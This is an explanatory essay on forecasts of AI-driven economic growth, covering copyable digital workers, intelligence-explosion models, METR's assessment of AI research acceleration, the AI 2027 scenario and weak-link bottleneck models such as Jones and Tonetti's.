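In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines a society with brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer models of particular human brains. An em thinks and feels like the person whose brain was scanned, but an owner can train one for a job and then copy it a million times. Hanson changes only this assumption about technology and uses standard theories from economics, physics and other fields to work out what would follow.

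*Brain emulation economies* (2015), a short article by Hanson, sets out the main economic results:

- Wages fall to what it costs to keep an em running. While an em earns more than its hardware and power cost, somebody can profit by making another, and competition continues until the profit is gone.
- The em population grows as fast as factories can build computers. Once renting an em costs much less than a person needs to live on, ems take over most work. Hanson expects people to retire and live comfortably on investments in the em economy, though this would not help anyone who had no investments.
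- The economy doubles every month or faster, because labour and capital can grow together.

Hanson also uses history to support the last result. By his figures, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. The two transitions made growth about 250 and 67 times faster. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But two transitions are very little to generalise from.

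The result for wages is better supported than the one for growth, because it needs only competition and cheap copying. The doubling time depends on how quickly factories can build more factories. Unless technology improves, the input-output figures above suggest a doubling time of at least six months, even with all output reinvested and every plant running continuously. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an earlier Hanson model, from 2001, in which growth rose from 4.3 percent a year to about 40 percent, which is also much slower than monthly doubling.

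The economist Bryan Caplan, in Econlib (2016), granted Hanson the technology but wrote that the reasoning from it "isn't very rigorous". Standard theories come from economies that double over decades, in which workers are people with childhoods and families, so applying them to a different kind of worker is a strong assumption. Hanson's conclusions about wages and population could still apply to other AI systems that are equally easy to copy, but his conclusions about how ems would live depend on ems having human minds.

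A review in the magazine Reason, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, describes doubling at least once a month as Hanson's "baseline". Here, "baseline" means the main version of a conditional scenario, which describes what would happen if ems arrived. Hanson gives only "a decent chance" that robots as smart as people will bring about the next era.

### How many copies existing hardware could run

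Copies compete for chips and power. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the effect of demand on the price of computing. If millions of firms want copies at once, the price of chips will rise and a copy will cost more than the 2023 figures suggest.

Researchers have estimated how many people's work AI could do on the available chips. *Compute as People*, a newsletter post, estimates that half an hour on an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, does an hour of expert work on tasks that AI can already do. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, starts from the roughly 19 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced each day. Dividing this total by the number of tokens that a person "thinks" in a working day gives 80 million workers. Dividing it by the number GPT-5 needs for a day's worth of software tasks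 gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI combines the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

| Estimate | Hardware | Method | Equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | All computing hardware in 2023 | Operations performed by the brain | 100 million at most |
| *Compute as People* | 4 million H100-equivalents, end of 2024 | Chip time per hour of expert work | 8 million |
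| Epoch AI | OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | Tokens | 7 million |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | Operations performed by the brain | 100,000 |

The two estimates for OpenAI differ by a factor of 70, although they cover the same chips. Nobody knows how much computing power a human-level system would need, and the newer methods count only tasks that AI can already do. Epoch AI concludes that 7 million workers would be too few for explosive growth even if AI could fully replace people.

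But the stock of chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) puts the world total at about 20 million H100-equivalents. At the workers-per-chip ratio in Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI, these could run about 290 million workers, or around 8 percent of the world's workforce. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If the world total grew that fast, it could run as many workers as there are in the human workforce in about two years. The world total will probably grow more slowly, because part of OpenAI's growth came from taking a larger share of the world's chips.

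Copies can also run faster than people, so the number of copies alone can understate how much work they can do. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 percent of its computing power. That would amount to 50 million workers at human speed.

Power looks like a serious but not absolute limit. OpenAI's chips drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's central estimate of how many workers those chips could run implies about 75 watts per worker. Running enough copies to match the world's workforce would take roughly 260 gigawatts, about half of average American electricity use. The estimate of workers has a wide range, so the estimate of the power they need does too.

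In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, the sequel to *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky replies that copies could expand their own supply of hardware by designing better chips and solar panels and directing the robots that mine the metals and run the factories. This is plausible over decades, but it doesn't settle how fast chip production could grow at first. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suggested that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck because their factories are complex and take a long time to equip. The series' author replied that chips are a small part of the capital an economy needs, but had not investigated the industry in detail. Even a small industry can slow all the others if more money doesn't make it grow faster.

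### Shared errors and duplicated research

Identical copies of a system make the same mistakes. If ten people independently check a design, and each has a one in ten chance of missing a flaw, the chance that they all miss it is one in ten billion. If ten identical copies check the design in the same way, the chance stays at one in ten. A firm that replaced a varied workforce with copies of one system could lose much of the protection it gets from people noticing different things.

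Firms could reduce the risk by using systems from competing developers, or by giving copies different training and instructions. Karnofsky suggests that a digital person could make hundreds of copies to try different approaches to a problem, then keep and multiply the most successful copy. This works when somebody can tell which copy succeeded, but otherwise the chosen copy's hidden flaws spread along with its strengths. A developer who finds a flaw, however, can correct it in every copy at once, which no employer can do with people. If firms still need people to check the work for remaining errors, the supply of people will limit growth again.

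Copies that do research face a different problem. Many will follow the same leads, and the easiest discoveries come first. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of how quickly ideas get harder to find. It implies that ten times as much research effort eventually only doubles productivity.

Even so, growth can accelerate. Suppose that, with technology unchanged, doubling the number of copies and machines doubles output. Doubling research effort at the same time eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent, so output grows to 2.5 times its original level, and so does the next round of investment. This feedback weakens only if doubling the copies and machines raises output by less than about 60 percent, which could happen if land or some other fixed input ran short.

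The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that research productivity is falling sharply and that Erdil and Besiroglu's result rests on "a few mammoth assumptions". Their calculation already includes the fall in research productivity, so that fall does not refute the result. But an estimate based on human researchers may not hold for millions of copies added within a few years. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* questions whether AI would leave the relationship between research effort and ideas unchanged. Copies could share results instantly and avoid repeating failed experiments, but copies of a single system might also be unusually likely to think of the same experiments.

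Duplicated research would weaken the case for accelerating growth more than the case for fast growth. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth exceeds 30 percent even if technology stays fixed, as long as copies are cheap enough.

### Why copies are not like a million new workers

Moll and Imas maintain that AI is different from adding a million new workers to the economy. Two of their five assumptions for double-digit growth point to important differences. One is that automation is fast and covers the whole economy, whereas a million people could take up almost any kind of work straight away. The other is that someone buys the output. New workers spend their wages on food, housing and other goods, while copies of an AI system need only hardware and power.

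Once firms adopted it, human-level AI would remove much of the first difference for cognitive work, but not the second. Imas illustrates the second difference in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* with an island where workers catch fish and gather coconuts for wealthy owners, who already eat as much of both as they want. If machines take over the fishing, workers move to gathering coconuts and spend their wages on cheaper fish, so output rises. But if machines gather the coconuts too, the workers have no wages to spend, and the owners have no reason to buy what the workers no longer can.

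Real people's wants are harder to satisfy than those of the island's owners. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that in most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents would multiply output many times over, without new technology. But for that to happen, most people would need income from something other than labour, such as shares or government payments.

Investment could also take the place of consumption. When a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day, others replied that factories could keep building factories even if consumers didn't want more goods, and that states might pay for an arms race. The reader objected that these were unusual scenarios, not a normal extension of today's economy. The objection has some force, because private firms usually build factories to sell goods. The highest growth rates in these models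 would require owners or governments that wanted more productive capacity for its own sake or for power over others.

Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho stake $240,000 that American GDP per person will not grow by 15 percent or more in any year through 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others stake $60,000 that it will. At those odds, MacAskill's side should expect to profit if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent, so its members can take the bet and still think explosive growth by 2033 unlikely.

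## The case for disruption from qualitative gains in intelligence

In the copying argument, AI systems are extra workers who do what people can already do. Systems that kept improving might also do work that no number of people could. That gain is harder to forecast than the gain from a larger workforce, because there is no data on work that nobody can do yet.

### Faster minds, more minds and better minds

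In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three ways minds could far surpass people. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organisation in many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, much as people are smarter than chimpanzees, which would not invent algebra even if a thousand of them had unlimited time.

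Ten workers get as much done as one who works ten times as fast when the work divides into separate jobs, such as answering customers' emails. But many steps in research depend on the result of the step before, so ten researchers can't do them at the same time. One researcher who works ten times as fast can finish ten such steps while an ordinary researcher finishes one.

Higher-quality intelligence is harder to replace with more people. Suppose that anyone who spends a year on a problem has a one in a thousand chance of solving it. If a thousand people work on it independently for a year, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and with 5,000 people the chance is above 99 percent. But if each person's chance is zero, even a million people working independently would not solve it.

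Standard growth models leave out the possibility of qualitative gains in intelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that these models add up research effort as if all of it were interchangeable. They therefore imply, implausibly in Tadepalli's view, that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

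The same assumption affects forecasts that treat AI as extra workers. At the rate Erdil and Besiroglu assumed, raising productivity eightfold takes a thousand times as much research effort. Better minds might find ideas that a thousand times as many ordinary researchers would miss. An estimate drawn from human research can't show how often that would happen.

Not every such idea would raise growth, either. A much cheaper way to store electricity would matter more to the economy than a deep theorem, and firms would still have to build and sell it. The argument from quality is therefore mainly a reason for forecasters to distrust the upper end of any range they derive from human workers, and it doesn't produce a growth rate by itself.

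### Would progress stop near the human level?

People use human-level AI as a milestone because it matters to them, but nothing about computers makes it a natural stopping point. The human brain had to evolve to fit in a skull and run on about 20 watts. Narayanan and Kapoor's AI as Normal Technology quotes Scott Alexander's argument that life on the African savanna put no pressure on people to become the best possible forecasters, so there is little reason to think they did. An AI system can have far more working memory than a person and use far more power.

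These considerations make better-than-human minds look possible, but they are little help in estimating how soon anyone could build one. Human level is special in that it is the level of the researchers now doing the work. If a system becomes harder to improve as it approaches the ability of the people improving it, progress could slow there. AI systems that take over the research might later stall near their own level for the same reason.

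Training is one way AI could make qualitative gains in intelligence. A model that learns by imitating experts has no examples of anything better, and human graders may not recognise an answer better than their own. But programmers who could never have beaten the world chess champion wrote programs that did. The result of each game showed whether the program had played well, so the programmers didn't need to recognise a brilliant move.

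A slowdown is therefore more likely where results are hard to check. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's tests of the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. That length had been doubling every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

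The new tests also included work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are behind on such work, but not that they will stall at human level. They suggest that AI could be well past human level in some kinds of research while still below it in others.

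### When AI research speeds itself up

AI could keep improving beyond the human level if it took over the research that improves it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version of this feedback loop. Better algorithms let a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. If the loop is strong enough, it leads to an "intelligence explosion", which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes as years of advances happening in months or less.

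The loop has to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. AI researchers have already made some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Whether progress speeds up depends on the return to research. In the simplest model, this is the number of times the effective research workforce doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if the return is above one, because the workforce then grows by more than enough to offset the rising difficulty, and slows if the return is below one.

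Tadepalli argues that two different returns must both exceed one. "Efficiency" is the amount of research that AI can do per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform. "Capability" is the share of research tasks that it can perform at all. The formulas are:

efficiency return = λη ÷ β

capability return = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β)

- λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and is below one when researchers duplicate one another's work.
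- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.
- η is the percentage by which a 1 percent improvement in AI technology raises the research that each chip can do.
- μ is the percentage by which the same improvement shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. It is 0.61 in Tadepalli's calculations, so each task is hard to do without.

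A gain in the quality of AI sustains itself only if AI also needs less computing power per task. A smarter system could take on more research tasks, but a company with a fixed number of chips would have to spread its computing power more thinly across them. Efficiency alone isn't enough either, because people would still have to do the tasks AI can't, which would slow the work. If AI can do half of all research tasks, even unlimited computing power raises a company's research capacity to only about six times what its human researchers could do alone. If AI can do 90 percent, the limit is about 370 times.

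Tadepalli estimates a capability return of 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimated efficiency return is much closer to the threshold, at 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of simulations that draw the uncertain inputs at random. The main unknown is how fast efficiency is improving, and existing estimates of this differ by a factor of about ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth leads to an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth do.

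An explosion in this sense need not be sudden. The table shows what Tadepalli's formula implies if efficiency determines the pace and the first doubling of total research to date, adjusted for duplication, takes one year.

| Efficiency return | Change in the time each further doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (low end of the interval) | 46% longer | 95 years |
| 1.00 (threshold) | none | 10 years |
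| 1.07 (central estimate) | 5% shorter | 8.1 years |
| 2.52 (high end of the interval) | 65% shorter | 1.5 years |

At the central estimate, ten doublings take about eight years instead of ten. Progress still accelerates, and in the formula it becomes infinite after about 21 years, but for most of that time it would look much like steady growth. Disruption within a few years would require a return well above one, and the 49 percent figure is not the probability of that.

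The estimates could be wrong in either direction. The capability return relies on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, which come from software and research tasks that METR could time people doing. If AI models lag on work that calls for judgement, the true return is lower. The model also leaves out the computing power needed to train new systems and run experiments, either of which could slow the loop. But it also holds the number of chips fixed, and a growing supply could speed the loop up.

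Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, consider a wider feedback loop that covers the whole economy. Discoveries in one field make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas. Software research could therefore help cause explosive growth even if it could not do so alone.

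In their simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and only 5 percent of research in other sectors. No real economy could reach such a singularity, so the result is best read as a sign that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it. They report that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. This matters more for an economic forecast than a software explosion alone, because it links better AI to output.

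### The *AI 2027* scenario

The best-known scenario based on the research loop is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that focuses on building AI to speed up AI research. In early 2026 the company's systems make its progress on algorithms 50 percent faster. An improved version later doubles the pace.

In the scenario AI 2027, a system called Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress at OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, by January 2027. Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, but its "research taste", or judgement about what to study next, only matches that of a scientist at the 25th percentile of the company's staff. Over the rest of the year, OpenBrain's systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task. Kokotajlo and his co-authors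 thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so the year could shrink to about ten weeks or stretch to five years.

Even in this scenario, faster research eventually runs into limits. The scenario's explanation of its method gives an example in which AI makes research 100 times faster. If people would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, the AI would run out after 18 to 37 days. Very fast research could therefore produce a large jump in ability followed by a plateau. How far AI gets depends on how much is left to discover, and we can't infer that from the speed of research.

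In November 2025 the project clarified in a note that 2027 had been its authors' single most likely year for AGI when the scenario came out, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year because delays have no fixed limit, while there is a limit to how much sooner AGI could arrive. Someone who gave 2027 a 20 percent chance and every other year less could still have a median in the 2030s. Readers who took the title as a central estimate therefore misunderstood the forecast, although the title made that mistake easy.

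### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The most direct evidence on the loop is the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic, which METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This evidence applies to well-specified tasks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks examining data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration.

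The size of the acceleration is less certain. METR's main estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

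Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts METR's result several months ahead of *AI 2027*. METR's figure is for overall progress, while the scenario's multipliers cover only algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress there. If only that half speeds up, algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast for overall progress to double, and OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional company, doesn't reach that pace until January 2027. But METR also said it would not be surprised if the true overall figure were nearer 1.3. Algorithmic progress would then be only about 1.6 times as fast, close to the scenario's figure for the start of 2026, and Anthropic would be behind OpenBrain.

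Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be to double overall progress. Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates that this doubling requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Better algorithms take both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays on its old path, labour has to speed up by the square of that amount, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner.

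Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's result. Cotra compares the effect to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside. This is much more useful than ten times as many colleagues, who would have to coordinate and wait for one another. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much however many people it hired. If she is right, a forecast based on headcount would already miss some of AI's benefit to the company, even without a qualitative gain in intelligence.

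But a doubled pace doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because better tools could double the speed of research once and leave it there. Evidence that the return exceeds one would be a speed-up that kept growing even if the company stopped adding chips and staff. Cotra writes in a subtitle that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That condition is still an assumption, since METR measured the acceleration but not whether it compounds.

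Lorica reports that METR looked for obstacles and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside forecasters therefore have good reason to take the acceleration seriously, but they can't yet tell which row of the table above describes Anthropic.

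Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. By the end of November, its new chief was crediting recursive self-improvement for the recovery of the company's Gemini models, according to DeepTech深科技's Chinese article *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* ("Why is Gemini suddenly good again?", 2026).

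Conditions may have changed within those weeks, or the chief may have used "recursive self-improvement" to mean any help that AI gives its developers. The October report deserves more weight as a measurement because it compared progress with an earlier trend. It also shows that AI can write most of a company's code without noticeably speeding up the company's research. Forecasters who use the share of AI-written code to judge how close recursive self-improvement is could be badly misled.

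### Human ability with tools

In their 2025 guide on AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on how one defines it. They think human intelligence is special because people master tools, including AI, not because of their biology. Better AI can therefore also make people more capable. Bostrom's definitions compare machines with human minds, and the result depends on which tools the people may use.

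Forecasters can resolve this ambiguity by stating which tools people are assumed to have. For wages, the useful comparison is between AI working alone and a person working with the same AI. The value of human work can fall even if every new tool makes people more capable. Suppose an expert passes on a system's answers without improving them. Together they do exactly as well as the system alone, so AI has not surpassed people who use AI, but an employer would have no reason to keep paying the expert.

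Narayanan and Kapoor also made two predictions that could count against their view if they turn out to be wrong. They predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predicted that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They expect there to be relatively few real-world tasks in which AI far surpasses people, as it has in chess.

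The argument about forecasting is that good forecasters are already close to the "irreducible error", the error that nobody could remove with the information available. Suppose all the available information about an election gives a candidate a 60 percent chance of winning. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 60 percent can expect a score of 0.24, and someone who mistakenly says 70 percent can expect 0.25. A superhuman forecaster with the same information could expect no better than 0.24, so it could beat good human forecasters only slightly.

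The example supports Narayanan and Kapoor only if experts do get that close. AI could gain a large lead by finding patterns in existing information that experts had missed. It could also collect better information, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the limit moves as data improve, and they expect people to benefit too. This makes the prediction hard to refute. Limiting people to "simple" tools makes it easier to test, because it rules out an expert who merely repeats a more capable system's answer. But the prediction has no deadline and no threshold for "meaningfully".

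The prediction about persuasion covers only persuading people to act against their own interests. AI could become better than people at selling products or changing political opinions without refuting it, because buyers and voters may not be acting against their interests. The prediction is also about skill, while much of the social effect could come from scale. A system only as persuasive as a trained person could still hold millions of personal conversations at once.

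Even if both predictions hold, they don't settle whether qualitative gains would disrupt the economy. Elections depend on chance and on other people's choices, so greater intelligence may help little in forecasting them. It could help much more in chip design and drug discovery. The research loop requires AI to surpass people in only one field, AI research. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that developers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement and that AI researchers may be unusually bad at finding new paradigms. METR's findings a year later suggest that the first judgement was too confident, at least about how much AI would help. The findings don't settle the second, because faster progress on well-specified tasks doesn't show that AI can find a new paradigm.

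## The case for large gains held back by bottlenecks

Even if AI does learn to find new paradigms and surpasses people at research and most other cognitive work, output could grow far more slowly than AI's abilities. Making almost anything takes many tasks, and doing some of them much better achieves little if the others don't improve. A forecaster who starts from the bottleneck baseline can therefore accept most of what AI companies predict about their systems and still expect single-digit growth, as Moll and Imas do. They describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in capabilities has already begun.

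Computers are the standard precedent for large gains held back by bottlenecks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who observes that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Computers also did not come to dominate spending. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of American private business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent because the price of computing power fell faster than firms increased the amount they bought.

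### Production with weak links

Economists call a task that holds back the rest a weak link. Michael Kremer modelled the idea in 1993, and Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied it to AI in 2019. In their model, as Jones and Tonetti summarise it, people and machines each have a fixed productivity at every task, and machines take over more tasks on a schedule set by the modeller. Bottlenecks may limit growth, but growth can explode if AI fully automates both production and research. In 2024 Benjamin Jones and Liu also let machines become more productive. Automation then raises the share of income that goes to capital, while better machines lower it. These effects can balance, so growth can stay steady even when automation is far from complete.

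How much the weak links limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. If σ is below one, every task is essential, so output stays limited even when the supply of some tasks is unlimited. When σ is 0.5, production works like a journey in two equal halves. Even if the first half becomes instantaneous, the journey still takes half as long as before.

Now suppose that AI makes a share s of all tasks free, and that the people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks and are just as productive there. Output then rises by a factor of:

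(1 − s)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

If half of all tasks become free, each remaining task gets twice as many workers, which doubles output. When σ is close to zero, that is the whole gain. When σ is 0.5, output doubles again for the same reason the traveller's speed does, so it quadruples altogether. If output doubles over 20 years, it grows 3.5 percent a year, and if it quadruples, it grows 7.2 percent a year.

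The table gives the multiple of today's output, with the annual growth needed to reach it in 20 years in brackets.

| Share of tasks that AI makes free | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 (3.5%) | 2.7 (5.1%) | 4 (7.2%) |
| 90% | 10 (12%) | 27 (18%) | 100 (26%) |
| 99% | 100 (26%) | 720 (39%) | 10,000 (58%) |

The last tasks to be automated matter most, because going from 90 to 99 percent of tasks automated multiplies output by as much as automating the first 90 percent did. An economy could therefore grow slowly for a long time and then speed up sharply.

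When s reaches one, the formula divides by zero. Machines then do every task, including building more machines, so no task depends on a limited supply of people. Output can grow as fast as the machines' owners reinvest it, as in the models of cheap copying. The model is also least reliable at this point. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction* warns that the further economists take a model from the conditions it was designed to explain, the more likely one of its simplifications is to matter. Here the simplification is that only labour is scarce.

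The gains in the table are also generous, because they assume that an accountant can become an equally good electrician. Jones and Tonetti calculate the gain if no one changes occupation. If AI did all cognitive labour for free, and that labour accounted for a third of GDP, output would rise by only about 18 percent with σ at 0.3. In the same model, output would rise by 48 percent if the displaced workers doubled the supply of manual labour. Few accountants would retrain in a year or two, but over 20 years new workers would choose different careers, so the actual gain probably lies between these two figures.

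A very small bottleneck also limits output less if workers can move into it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies human verification as the ultimate weak link, which would prevent a singularity even if AI automated 99 percent of execution. But if everyone could move into verification, output would rise at least a hundredfold before a shortage of people stopped its growth, as the bottom row of the table shows.

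### Fitting the model to past automation

Jones and Tonetti measured how quickly machines have taken over tasks, then used the results to simulate the future. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. By this count, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

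Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They cite studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat those values as an upper bound on σ, because firms can also replace labour by automating more tasks, which σ leaves out.

With these numbers, the formula above explains nearly all the growth in labour productivity since 1950. People's share of tasks fell from 67 to 19 percent, which would raise output about sixfold, or 2.5 percent a year, compared with the measured rate of 2.3 percent. Jones and Tonetti infer that people barely improved at the tasks they kept, while machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87 percent of later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened.

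This depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation. If the true pace was half that, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti report this themselves and call their measurement "heroic".

For the simulations, they add a feedback loop. Automation raises output, higher output pays for more research, and research improves the machines, which then take over more tasks. They run the model with two sets of parameters:

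- AI continues the past, and machines keep improving at the rate of the whole private business sector. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be if growth had not accelerated.
- AI breaks with the past, and machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, or 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

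Jones (2026) raised the fast path's figure for 2040 to 13 percent in the May 2026 slides of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The fast path's dates shouldn't be taken literally, because in the March version it begins with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate. The dates are more useful as a count of years from when machines everywhere start improving the way computers do.

### Which assumptions lead to steady or explosive growth

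The long-run outcome depends on the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve. In their main case, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and the result then depends on how strongly growth feeds back on itself:

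Φ = λ ÷ (1 − φ) × (θ for people + θ for machines × capital share ÷ labour share)

- λ measures how much extra research spending speeds up discovery.
- φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones, and is negative when ideas get harder to find.
- Each θ measures how much new ideas raise the productivity of people or of machines.

Growth explodes if Φ is above one, but if Φ is below one it settles at Φn ÷ (1 − Φ), where n is population growth. Jones and Tonetti get a Φ of 0.95 with the parameters for private business and 2.06 with those for the computer industry.

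With population growth of 1 percent a year, a Φ of 0.95 implies steady growth of 19 percent. That is a high forecast, but it is too sensitive to Φ to rely on, since the formula gives 9 percent at 0.90 and 99 percent at 0.99. The path to the long run matters more than the final growth rate. With the private business parameters, the three long-run cases look the same for about 75 years, so a forecaster working to 2040 doesn't need to know whether machines will ever do everything. Even with the computer industry's parameters, weak links delay the explosion by about 40 years.

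### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Moll and Imas concede that a textbook growth model can easily produce an explosion, since replacing labour with capital removes diminishing returns. They object that such models depend on five assumptions, all of which would have to hold for double-digit growth to arrive soon:

1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
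3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. Technology advances explosively because AI automates research and development.

The assumption about spending applies the weak-link argument to shoppers. An industry's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its own growth multiplied by its share of spending. Suppose automated industries grow by 30 percent a year and the rest of the economy by 1 percent. If the automated industries receive 40 percent of spending, GDP grows by 12.6 percent. If their prices fall so far that they receive only 10 percent, GDP grows by 3.9 percent, even though they are growing as fast as before. Computers' share of spending fell after 2000.

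Cyber incidents are on the list because weak links also make an economy fragile. Jones notes that damaging one link can be very costly, for example if a criminal uses AI to hack the financial system. AI could cause such harm immediately, even though its benefits would not arrive until most links were strong.

Research has weak links too, such as the tasks left to people in Tadepalli's model of AI research.

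The five conditions are more likely to hold together than they would be if they were independent, because AI that automated most work quickly would probably automate much of research too. If they were independent and each had a 70 percent chance, the chance of all five would be 17 percent. The last condition may not be necessary. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, sufficiently cheap copies produce explosive growth even if technology doesn't improve. Fast automation and continued demand are harder to do without, and Moll and Imas's case rests mostly on those two conditions.

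### Where a baseline of 4 to 5 percent could come from

Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent annual growth covers only the next 10 to 15 years, and they make no claim about 2080 or 2100. They point out that even Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario. The table uses the weak-link formula to show how much automation different growth rates would take, assuming that σ is 0.3 and that the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI.

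| Average growth over 15 years | Tasks AI must make free if all displaced workers move | If nobody moves |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 22% | 57% |
| 10% | 55% | 93% |
| 16.6% | 75% | 99% |

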